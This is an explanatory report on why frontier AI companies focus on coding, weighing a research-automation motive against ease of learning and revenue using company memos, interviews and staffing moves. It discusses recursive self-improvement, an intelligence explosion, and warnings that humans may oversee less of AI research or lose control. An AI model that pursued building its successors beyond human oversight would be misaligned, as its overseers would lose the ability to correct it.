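# Automating AI research as a reason AI companies prioritize coding and machine-learning engineering

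## What AI research consists of, and three explanations for the focus on code

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models for part of this work. Some want to automate nearly all of it, and OpenAI has published target dates. These companies' models also tend to be better at programming than at most other office work. People disagree about how far these two facts are connected. Some think the companies train for code first because an AI that codes well can help build the next AI. Others say that code is easy for models to learn, or that it is what customers pay for.

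### The work behind a better model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that a company first trains to predict text and then trains further to be useful. Researchers improve the next version mostly by trying changes, such as a different mix of data or a different network design. A team trains a small model with the change, compares it with the old one, and adds the change to the main training run if it helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, also lists writing the evaluations that judge a model, building the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, and catching bugs and unsafe behavior during training. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

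*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. It defines AI research, or "AI R&D", as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, and even designing chips. Raising money, hiring people and renting computers support the work but are not its core.

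Toner and colleagues then divide the work by the two jobs that most frontier companies hire for. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it to prevent crashes, fix bugs, make programs run faster, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. The jobs overlap, and one person often does both. The engineers' tasks can fairly be called "research engineering", while people in the field describe the scientists' tasks in terms of research judgment or "research taste". Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work in almost the same way.

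*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six phases. O\*NET is a US government catalogue that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher is too broad for this purpose (one task is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch wrote its own list.

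| Phase | What people do in it | How much of it is code |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to work on, what to continue and where resources go | Almost none |
| Design | Work out research ideas and engineering specifications | Some |
| Build | Write code and assemble datasets | Nearly all |
| Run | Carry out training and evaluation runs, keep hardware healthy, serve models to users | Most |
| Analyze | Study experiments, models, deployed systems and outside work | Mixed: statistics and plots are code, interpretation is not |
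| Communicate | Report findings, give feedback, record decisions | Almost none |

The right-hand column is a rough estimate from the task descriptions. Epoch's own ratings measure how much current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Nobody writes a new program in the "Run" phase, but part of the work is watching a training run, noticing when something goes wrong and getting the run working again, which people do with log files and a command line. This suits a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps toward a goal that a person sets.

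Coding and debugging also take up far more of the working day than coming up with ideas, or did when people still wrote the code themselves. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. They said that ideas and engineering were both crucial, but that forming hypotheses was quick by comparison, and engineering stayed central even for those who had moved into planning and management. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of "sparse attention", a version of the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others that needs less computation. Eight interviews are too few to establish how time is divided inside a frontier company, but they do explain why all eight researchers expected engineering to drive any automation of their field over the following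 five years.

OpenAI has since sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch's phases. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

Toner and colleagues describe the same work as a ladder of four rungs, which from bottom to top are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, generating ideas, and strategy and leadership. The lower two are roughly engineers' work and the upper two scientists' work. At the time of writing, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) for either of the upper two.

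### Reinforcement learning and automatic scoring

The lack of tests for the upper rungs makes progress there hard to measure. It is a bigger problem for training models, because much of training now relies on reinforcement learning, which depends on scores. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, but someone has to supply a task, the tools for working on it and a way of scoring the result. This package is called a training environment.

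Code is easy to score. Software projects usually come with tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should, and a computer can run them automatically. Some research engineering is just as easy to score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The score is the measured running time. Anthropic uses this exercise to measure its models, but it has everything a training environment needs.

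In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, listed three properties an environment needs for a model to "practice" a task. It has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that each attempt gets a score. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the related point that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Examples include solving a sudoku and building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but very little time to try out.

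Much work lacks this asymmetry. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) explains for lay readers that the method does less well in creative writing and philosophy. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner adds business strategy, event planning and scheduling summer camps for several children, which is not intellectually demanding but still offers nothing obvious to score. Companies partly get around this by having a second language model do the grading, though the grades can be no better than the model that gives them. Toner and colleagues report that this now happens on a massive scale.

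Research judgment is hard to verify. Paleka (2025) points out in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that the results showing whether an idea was good are sparse and come long after the idea itself. If getting those results takes weeks and a great deal of computing power, research judgment fails Karpathy's second condition even where it meets the other two.

### The feedback argument

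The idea that machines might design better machines is much older than language models. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, presented it to an audience at IBM in the late 1950s. Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that once a machine is good enough, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" then occurs. He supposed that the first such machine might cost $100 million, and he expected a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many.

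People usually cite the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers treats this as the basic argument that later discussions build on.

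In the version of the argument now current at AI companies, the AI only has to be good at AI research, and at first only at part of it, whereas Good's machine has to beat people at everything before the process starts. Suppose a coding agent writes the code for an experiment in an hour, when an engineer needed a week. The team can then try more ideas each month. Some of them work, so the next model is better, at coding among other things, and takes over more of the research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

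According to Anthropic, an AI that is good at code but mediocre at judgment can speed up AI research a lot. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between, progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The standard reply is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If coding takes 80 percent of a project's hours and judgment takes the rest, an AI that reduced the coding hours to nothing would cut the project to a fifth of its original length, and further gains in coding would not shorten it. OpenAI accepts a form of this argument. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it regards computing power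 as a separate limit.

Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about which picture is right. Some expected AI to clear each bottleneck soon after reaching it, so that progress compounds. Others expected a plateau, or thought people would keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI could not yet make. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, since both camps can explain away new findings. The discussion supported two reasons to care about the answer. Humans are likely to oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, and they will have less time to react if it speeds up.

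### Why coding might lead

A company can believe every step of the feedback argument and still train its models on code for some other reason.

According to the research-motive explanation, companies prioritize coding because they want AI that speeds up their own research. Paleka says flatly that everyone serious about winning is trying to automate "one job: AI R&D". He argues that the industry is too small to have many priorities, so skills unrelated to research can wait unless they bring in money. He would have companies start with turning instructions into code, running experiments, checking for suspicious logic and raising the alarm when a run goes wrong, rather than with research taste. These tasks take up researchers' time and are usually easy to score. When one isn't, a company can record its own staff doing it and train a model to imitate them.

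The ease-of-learning explanation does not depend on a company's motives. Code is plentiful, digital and easy to check, so a company would end up with models that are unusually good at coding whatever its goals. Toner adds that a codebase is already text that anyone can paste into a model. She contrasts this with a colleague's job managing grants, which involves several clumsy university portals, partly outdated guidance and knowing which person to call.

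The revenue explanation is that AI companies prioritize coding because customers pay for it. Businesses spend heavily on software development and will buy tools that make their engineers faster. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, published in June 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic were spending far more than they earned, discusses this explanation alongside the other two. Its writer, Mark Sullivan, suspects that revenue is not the main motive.

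All three account for the plain fact that models are good at code. They come apart elsewhere.

| Explanation | Spending that cannot earn money | Differences between companies | Hard-to-score research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research motive | Heavy, including on tools and models that never go on sale | Coding stands out most at the companies most set on automating research | Companies pay for slow, costly scoring, and models improve here sooner than at hard-to-score work outside AI |
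| Ease of learning | Goes wherever scores are cheap, with no preference for research over puzzles or games | Small, since code is equally easy for everyone | Models lag, as they do on all other hard-to-score work |
| Revenue | Little | Coding stands out most where the customers are programmers and businesses | Companies neglect them, since few customers want them |

The spending test is imperfect because a company that speeds up its research this year only to sell a better product next year would have much the same accounts as one that wanted automated research for its own sake. Cases where a company gives up sales, for instance by keeping a strong model for its own staff, are more informative.

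Comparing companies is also difficult, because a firm that sells mainly to programmers and wants to automate its own research fits two of the explanations. A high coding score alone is weak evidence that a company prioritizes coding, since a company with more computing power may do better at everything. A more useful comparison is between capability profiles, the patterns of what models do well and badly across kinds of task.

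Hard-to-score research tasks offer the clearest test between the research motive and ease of learning, but only if models improve at them. If models got better at choosing experiments while staying poor at business strategy, ease of learning would be a weak explanation. If they stayed poor at both, the companies might not have cared about automating research, or they might have tried hard and failed. Following Paleka's advice to start with the easy chores would also delay progress on the harder tasks for a while.

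Companies may also focus on code out of habit, without any strategy, though from outside this would look the same as a plan to automate AI research. Toner and colleagues observe that the people building these models know AI research better than any other work, so they naturally develop and test models on it.

All three explanations can be true at once. In a 2026 interview, summarized on MarketNews, Karpathy attributed the unevenness of AI abilities to how easily a task can be verified and how much attention it gets in training. The first factor corresponds to the ease-of-learning explanation. The second is a choice, which a company can make for the sake of its customers, its own research or both. Revenue from coding tools also pays for research computing, so even a company that cared only about research would have reason to sell them. It is unclear how much each explanation contributes. That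 depends on how much of the training on code would continue if businesses stopped buying coding tools, and on whether companies would still pay to train AI to run experiments if that work were much harder to score.

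## What company leaders say in memos, interviews and published targets

Leaders at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have said they want AI to speed up their own research, and all four companies have built coding agents for their own researchers. Their audiences have ranged from a few hundred engineers to the readers of a company blog. Some leaders also give other reasons for prioritizing coding, such as sales or its value as practice for general reasoning. People can give a high-minded reason for a choice they made on other grounds, so the audience and the company's later actions matter when judging a stated reason.

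### Brin's note to Gemini staff, February 2025

Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work on the company's AI after ChatGPT appeared. On February 26, 2025, he posted a note to the employees who work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The first report of it, The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025), dealt mostly with working hours, because Brin had called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". A day later, The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* published the full text. The note has nine headings, the first on code and the second on working hours.

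Under "Code matters most", Brin wrote that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can match people at intellectual work in general. Takeoff is the period when AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. Brin expected the process to need "a lot of human help" at first, "so the most important is our code performance". He didn't explain why the need for human help makes code most important, but presumably he meant that while people still choose the ideas, the AI's contribution is to write and run the code that tests them. That would be the modest version of the feedback argument, in which AI takes over research engineering well before research judgment.

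Brin also wanted the AI to work on Google's own software, and he asked his staff to become the most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world by using it. He doesn't mention customers or sales under the heading on code. Two later headings are also about the speed of research. He wrote that staff couldn't wait 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Google's computing cluster, and that they needed lots of ideas they could test quickly in small experiments. He discusses products mainly at the end, where he complains that Google's are full of filters.

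The note is good evidence of what Brin believed. According to The Verge, he meant it for a small audience of AI researchers at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini. They had no use for a message written for investors, and they could check what he told them against their own work. But a note to hundreds of employees can leak, and Brin had to take that into account. He was also urging engineers to work longer hours, which gave him a reason to talk about a "final race to AGI" instead of a rival's sales figures.

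The note is weaker evidence about Google. Brin had no formal role beyond his board seat, as The Verge points out, and Demis Hassabis ran the division. A co-founder's opinion is influential, but it doesn't by itself move engineers or computers between projects.

### Meta's agents for its own use, April 2025

Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same connection in public. In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described to him a view that Patel attributed to other AI companies. According to this view, a company that has fully automated software engineering and AI research can run millions of copies of its artificial engineers. Those copies might then repeat the advance from Llama 1 to Llama 4, the first and latest versions of Meta's language model, in weeks or months.

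Zuckerberg called this "pretty compelling" and said, "That's why we have a big coding effort too." Meta doesn't mainly sell software to businesses, so it was building its coding agents primarily for itself. "We're not trying to build a general developer tool," he told Patel. Meta wanted a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance Llama research, and it had connected them to its internal tools. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for these efforts. He meant a system that goes beyond autocomplete by taking a goal, running tests, finding problems and writing better code than a very good engineer on the team.

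Of all the leaders' statements, this one comes closest to expressing a pure research motive, because Zuckerberg gives that motive and also rules out the obvious commercial one. It should be discounted a little because Patel had just made the argument and Zuckerberg only had to agree. Meta was also behind on coding at the time, and it is easy for a company to say it isn't competing in a market where it has little to sell.

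The rest of the interview makes it doubtful that research came first at Meta. Zuckerberg said that the company's benchmark was "user value in Meta AI", its consumer assistant, and that he expected the most popular kind of AI to be quick, natural to talk to and present throughout the day. Patel asked why he would bother with personal assistants if superhuman intelligence was within reach. Zuckerberg answered that self-improvement was "just one aspect of the flywheel", because people also need time to get used to assistants and companies need time to build data centers. So he accepted much of the feedback argument and still gave priority to a product for people who don't write code. Believing the argument therefore isn't enough to explain why a company puts code first. Zuckerberg also named Anthropic as the company that had "really focused on coding".

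Meta later changed course somewhat. In August 2026 the newsletter The Rundown AI reported that Meta had joined the "coding-agent race" with Muse Code. That fits poorly with what Zuckerberg had said sixteen months earlier, although a company can turn an internal tool into a product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this happened at his company.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's leaders have given both a research reason and a commercial reason for concentrating on code. In a mid-2025 profile of Amodei, the newsletter Big Technology reported that the company chose code generation because it could help speed up model development and because programmers would adopt a good tool quickly. This is the newsletter's wording, based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist,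 told the newsletter that AI was "definitely speeding us up quite a bit". He said an intelligence explosion, perhaps with human help, could be two or three years away or could take much longer.

Amodei has linked Anthropic's decision to sell to businesses to its goal of building better models. He told Big Technology that an ordinary chatbot user might not care whether a model's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, but that a drug company would. Selling to the drug company therefore "gives a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible". If he is right, Anthropic picked its customers partly for the pressure they would put on its research, which makes its commercial and technical motives hard to separate.

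At about the same time, Amodei talked to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, about where Anthropic's money came from. Coding was the fastest-growing use of its models. Amodei's main explanation was that programmers adopt new technology early and are "very socially and technically adjacent" to the people who develop AI, whereas a bank or an insurer takes years to change how it works. He mentioned only in passing that Anthropic had "focused on coding". His account explains the growth in sales and shows that Anthropic had a large commercial reason to keep focusing on coding, but it doesn't explain why the company started doing so.

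Later in the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic probably works on some things, such as science and biomedicine, more than their immediate profitability would justify, because it thinks they are worthwhile. He spoke in the same way about the developing world and about work for the US military and intelligence agencies. He used coding as an example of an easier source of revenue. Anthropic had a defense contract worth at most $200 million, and he said that getting the same amount from "some coding startup" would have taken a tenth of the effort.

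By February 2026, Amodei was giving the research reason much more prominence. Patel asked him how Anthropic had come to make Claude Code, its coding agent. Amodei answered that around the beginning of 2025 he had told staff that an AI company could now get "nontrivial acceleration of your own research" from coding models. He encouraged people to experiment with a tool for this, which may first have been called Claude CLI. It spread quickly inside the company, and he concluded that Anthropic should probably sell it. He said Anthropic launched a coding model and not a pharmaceutical company because its staff were programmers, who knew what the tool needed and could report problems fast.

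This account of motive has some problems. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, at most about two months after Amodei's suggestion. His own later estimate of the gain for research was also small. He told Patel that coding models were giving a speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent in early 2026 and maybe 5 percent six months earlier, which "didn't matter". The acceleration he was talking about at the start of 2025 must therefore have been mostly a hope, though he may well have acted on it. It is also possible that the tool was useful internally and that the larger purpose was added when the story was retold.

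Amodei's account also leaves out an earlier decision, the choice of training data and tasks for the models. He began by saying that Anthropic already had models that "were good at coding", then explained why it built an agent around them. Anthropic may have had different reasons for training the models as it did.

In the same interview he said most clearly that code should come first because it helps research. He said that AI research includes coding but is broader, and that parts of it are not going fast. But once AI models can code and then build the next models, he said, they will get better at everything else sooner. He said one of the biggest priorities within Anthropic is removing the remaining obstacles to "closing the loop", so that AI can carry out every step of making its successor. He also described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and an effort to keep revenue growing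 tenfold a year.

Anthropic's decision to sell Claude Code supports the revenue explanation. Amodei conceded to Patel that Anthropic is "not perfectly good" at preventing other AI companies from using its models internally. Rivals that use them get some of the same speed-up, and Anthropic accepted this when it sold the agent. A company that cared only about its research lead would have kept the agent to itself. Anthropic could argue that the sales help its research by paying for computers, but its research plan would then depend on programmers continuing to buy.

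### OpenAI's research intern, October 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI went further than its rivals by setting dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave September 2026 as the date for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported the following March that building such a researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to pursue that goal. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

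On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. The company said it was making strong progress toward the 2028 target, and it describes that later system as also working under human supervision.

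Nobody outside OpenAI has certified the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company chose the goal, defined it, measured it and judged whether it had been met. The definition is easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may get. The phrase "can carry out" is true even of a system that manages such tasks only some of the time. The lack of a limit on help matters because, according to OpenAI's own records, over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

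The goal may also have become more modest. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, a secondhand account from the spring of 2026, describes Altman's promise as a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyze data and make small scientific discoveries. Heaven's report from the same period also calls the intern "autonomous". In September OpenAI called it "automated" and put it under human direction, and its definition didn't include discoveries. But Heaven's report already says the intern should handle tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI didn't add that part later.

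The targets are better evidence of motive than the claim to have met one of them. OpenAI promised an AI researcher and only implied a programmer, yet most of what it published in September to support its claim concerns coding agents. This use of code to pursue an announced research goal is what we would expect if companies prioritize coding in order to automate research. eWeek reports that people still decide what needs doing while several agents work on limited pieces of it. That is much closer to research engineering than to research judgment, and it is roughly what a company that started from code would expect to achieve first.

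Companies also write public targets for recruits, investors and governments. OpenAI's promise carries some weight because missing the deadline would have embarrassed the company, but it would carry more if someone else had written the test for whether OpenAI kept it.

OpenAI says little about money when it explains why it wants to automate research. It expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit, and to help with alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), because an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. A company that wanted to automate research anyway would have a motive to believe this. But OpenAI adds that these benefits don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement an outcome it should pursue. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki,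 OpenAI's chief scientist, published another post over the same holiday weekend calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules. Companies don't usually promote a project by having their chief scientist ask the industry to slow down, though OpenAI would lose less from a slowdown that also bound its competitors than from slowing down alone.

Anthropic had expressed a similar view in its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself. The company expected such systems to do enormous good for science and health care, but warned of a greater risk that humans would lose control of them.

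### Brin's second memo, April 2026

In April 2026 Brin wrote to Google DeepMind's staff again. To win "the final sprint", he wrote, Google had to close the gap in "agentic execution", meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with many steps, and "turn our models into primary developers" of its code. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes the memo from The Information, which first reported it. Heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reported that by then people inside DeepMind increasingly believed Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's, and Google had formed a special team to catch up.

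*Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*, in The Verge, quotes Brin as insisting that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks. Fourteen months earlier, he had asked the same staff to use Google's own AI.

The published parts of Brin's two memos differ, though news reports tend to treat them as one message. In 2025 Brin wrote that code matters because AI will improve itself. The published lines from 2026 are about a gap with a competitor. The Information's reporters called "AI takeoff" the end goal and a particular focus of Brin's, and The Verge writes only that he "apparently" sees better coding tools as a step toward it. They are very likely right, given what he wrote in 2025, but worry about losing customers would explain his own published words from 2026 equally well.

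Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, describes a town hall that same April at which Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, while Anthropic was pulling ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Woo, in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*, reported that the new team aimed to catch Anthropic "in the most lucrative AI applications". But according to TechRadar, the team's first priority was to make Gemini better at Google's own code, which earns no money directly. Google had both motives, and Brin is not known to have ranked them in writing.

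Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, holds a calmer version of Brin's view. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), he says that "all the leading labs are quite focused" on recursive self-improvement and that it would clearly speed up research but also bring risks. He calls the current stage "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems don't yet get better on their own. Hassabis is in a position to know what the industry is doing, although he has an interest in presenting Google's course as the normal one.

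Google's record since the first memo shows that a leader's declared priority can have little effect. Brin spoke in June 2026 at an event that Google DeepMind held with AGI House, a group for AI developers. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Sergey Brin* (2026), he admitted that Google had been late to focus on coding and called himself a "rabble rouser" who pushes the Gemini team. Two months later, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) they thought Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines because the company had failed to prioritize AI coding abilities. Brin had told them about a year and a half earlier that code mattered most.

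The engineers' complaint may mean that the research motive was never very strong at Google as a whole, but it fits equally well with a company that agreed with Brin and was slow to reorganize. Either way, someone who read only the leaked memo in early 2025 would have guessed wrongly which company would lead in coding agents.

### Start-ups with the same thesis

Some smaller companies started from the idea that automating coding would lead to more general AI. Magic, a San Francisco start-up, has described automating research and code generation as the most promising path to safe AGI. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, launched publicly in March 2025 and presented autonomous coding as its first step toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. A founder whose whole company depends on this idea probably believes it more firmly than an executive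 with other businesses to fall back on. But founders write such statements to raise money, and coding agents were also the easiest AI product to sell. Reflection's plans soon widened, and when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, it presented itself mainly as an American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Code as practice for reasoning

Leaders sometimes say they train models on code to improve their other abilities, a reason separate from research or customers. At the June 2026 event, Brin described "transfer", in which training a model on one class of problems makes it better at another. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI* quotes him as saying that training for coding "can help your math reasoning and vice versa". He suspected that learning to process images might similarly help a model reason through geometry problems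 given as text. Google once needed a specialized model for each such field, and he hadn't expected a single general model to become the best at so many of them.

If training on code greatly improves reasoning in other areas, a company that wanted good general reasoning and had no interest in automating research would still train heavily on code. To outsiders, it would look much like a company that wanted to automate AI research.

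Brin presented this as something Google had observed, and his description doesn't single out code. If mathematics helps coding as much as coding helps mathematics, a company could just as well start with mathematics. His examples of coding, mathematics and geometry also all involve problems with checkable answers, so a gain in one is little evidence of a gain in business strategy or managing people. If gains did transfer that far, the present situation would be harder to explain, because models trained so heavily on code should by now be about as good at other office work.

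Transfer, as Brin described it, happens within a single model that practices one skill and gets better at another. This differs from Amodei's claim that progress in coding will speed up everything else, because he was describing a model that helps people build its successor. The successor could be better at law or biology even if learning to code had taught the first model nothing about either. Only Amodei's claim is a form of the research motive, but Brin seems to hold both views. At the same event, Brin defined AGI as AI that can improve itself, granted that people with a broader definition were probably "more correct", and said that he was "deep into" self-improvement.

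Leaders hardly ever give as a reason that code was easier for models to learn. In the February 2026 interview, Patel, rather than Amodei, raised this explanation, suggesting that coding had advanced so fast because a codebase works as an external memory. This is close to Toner's point that a codebase is already text. Amodei largely accepted the description but drew a different lesson, that a model can pick up within one session what takes a person six months to learn.

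The other leaders' silence on this point is weak evidence against the ease-of-learning explanation. An executive who is asked why the company works on code is being asked for a purpose, so there is little reason to mention that code was easy for models to learn. Executives are also likely to describe whatever their models became good at as intended. Interviews and memos will therefore tend to overstate the role of strategy, even when everyone in them is sincere.

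## Where the money, staff and training tasks go

Engineers and computing power are scarce even at the richest AI companies, so a company that assigns them to coding must give up something else. This makes such decisions better evidence of its priorities than interviews. In the spring and summer of 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI all moved people or computers toward coding agents. Much of what they did would also make sense if they had no plans to automate AI research and only wanted to sell software tools or stop paying for another company's tools.

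### Google's models for its own code

In April 2026, Google DeepMind chose Sebastian Borgeaud to lead its new coding team. He had previously run Gemini's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, are directly involved. The team works on long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, where the model has to read through files and figure out what the user wants. These tasks are much closer to a research engineer's job than completing a line of code is.

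Google was also relying more heavily on models trained on its internal code, which looks very different from the public code that companies normally use to train coding agents. A model trained on it should therefore be more useful to Google's own engineers. But Google can't release such a model because it would contain trade secrets, according to heise online. Before this, Google's teams had typically built coding models for customers, according to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026). All three accounts rest on one report in The Information, which cited three people with knowledge of the plans.

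A company earns no subscription revenue from a model it only uses internally. If Google worked on coding only for direct revenue, it would probably have put these engineers and computers into a model that programmers could buy. The internal models are therefore some evidence that Google works on coding partly to automate AI research. They are better evidence than a high score on a coding test, which a company would want whether its motive was revenue or research.

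They are still far from proof. Google employs many engineers who don't work on AI research, and if they write code faster, Google can improve its advertising, search and cloud products sooner. Apple relies on models it developed with Google for its new Siri, so it is hardly racing to automate AI research, yet heise online reports that Apple is also training its developers to use AI coding tools internally. Teaching staff to use a tool is much cheaper than training a special model for them, but it reflects the same wish for faster engineers.

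Google also expects the internal models to help it build better public ones, so some of the revenue may only be delayed. Keeping them private doesn't lose Google any sales, because it couldn't safely sell models full of trade secrets. It gives up only the computing power and staff time it spends on them. If Google had a coding model it could safely sell but kept it for its researchers, that would be stronger evidence of its priorities.

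It would help to know who uses the internal models, and for what. A Google spokesperson said that the company's coding tools were "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development", which suggests they are used for AI research, although this is the company's own account. Google also ranks teams by how much they use its internal coding tool, Jetski, and some teams outside DeepMind require engineers to attend AI training sessions. These measures look more like an effort to change how the whole company writes software than an effort to automate AI research. Google was behind Anthropic in using AI to write code. Its chief financial officer had said in February that AI wrote about half of its code, while the head of Claude Code said that AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's.

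A few months later Google widened the team's job. The Information reported that the group, which began as a short-term effort, now had a formal structure and was to change how Google trains its models so that they would also improve at other work, such as creating presentations. Businesses will pay for models that make better presentations, but that skill does very little for AI research.

### Meta's engineers as a source of training data

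Meta has committed more staff to this than Google is known to have. In the summer of 2026 Maher Saba, who runs Meta's Applied AI Engineering organization, asked engineers across the company to use MetaCode, its in-house coding agent, for at least one code change a week. According to The Information, the request went to thousands of engineers, and Saba encouraged them to fix the agent's mistakes and submit the corrections. He said their use of MetaCode had already improved the coding abilities of Meta's latest model, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta planned to train its next model, known internally as "Watermelon", on the same corrections.

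Other engineers now produce training data as their whole job. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* says Saba's unit has around 6,500 people and gives an estimate that one in five or six Meta engineers may be labeling data full time. Looking only at infrastructure and product teams, Gergely says in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* that they lost 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to this work. The Free Press Journal describes the work as largely writing puzzles and coding problems to train and evaluate models. The transfers were compulsory, and many of the people affected hated them. Zuckerberg told staff in April that Meta's engineers were considerably more intelligent than outside contractors and so better suited to the work.

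Few companies would move that many engineers off their products for a minor goal, so coding must matter a great deal to Meta. But Meta also has an ordinary financial reason to want its own agent. Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that the company has been trying to reduce its reliance on expensive coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The revenue explanation is usually about what an AI company can earn from coding tools, but a company with tens of thousands of staff can also save a lot by not buying them.

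Mann's report also suggests why Meta needed its engineers to do the work by hand. Meta avoided distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), which would have been the easy way to catch up. It strictly limited how the applied AI engineers could use Claude Code and Codex, and one memo told teams to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into Meta's training data. The people at Meta who could write good corrections without a rival's model were mostly its own programmers.

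In 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta was building coding and research agents to advance its Llama models. The 2026 program may well serve that purpose, but a correction to Instagram code trains MetaCode on Instagram's code. Nobody has reported how many of the corrections or coding problems concern training AI models.

### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI took resources away from its video-generation app, Sora, announcing on March 24, 2026, that it would shut the app down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, for research as well as for customers. The Information adds that OpenAI employees had complained about this. The closure ended a deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and licensed more than 200 characters for Sora's videos.

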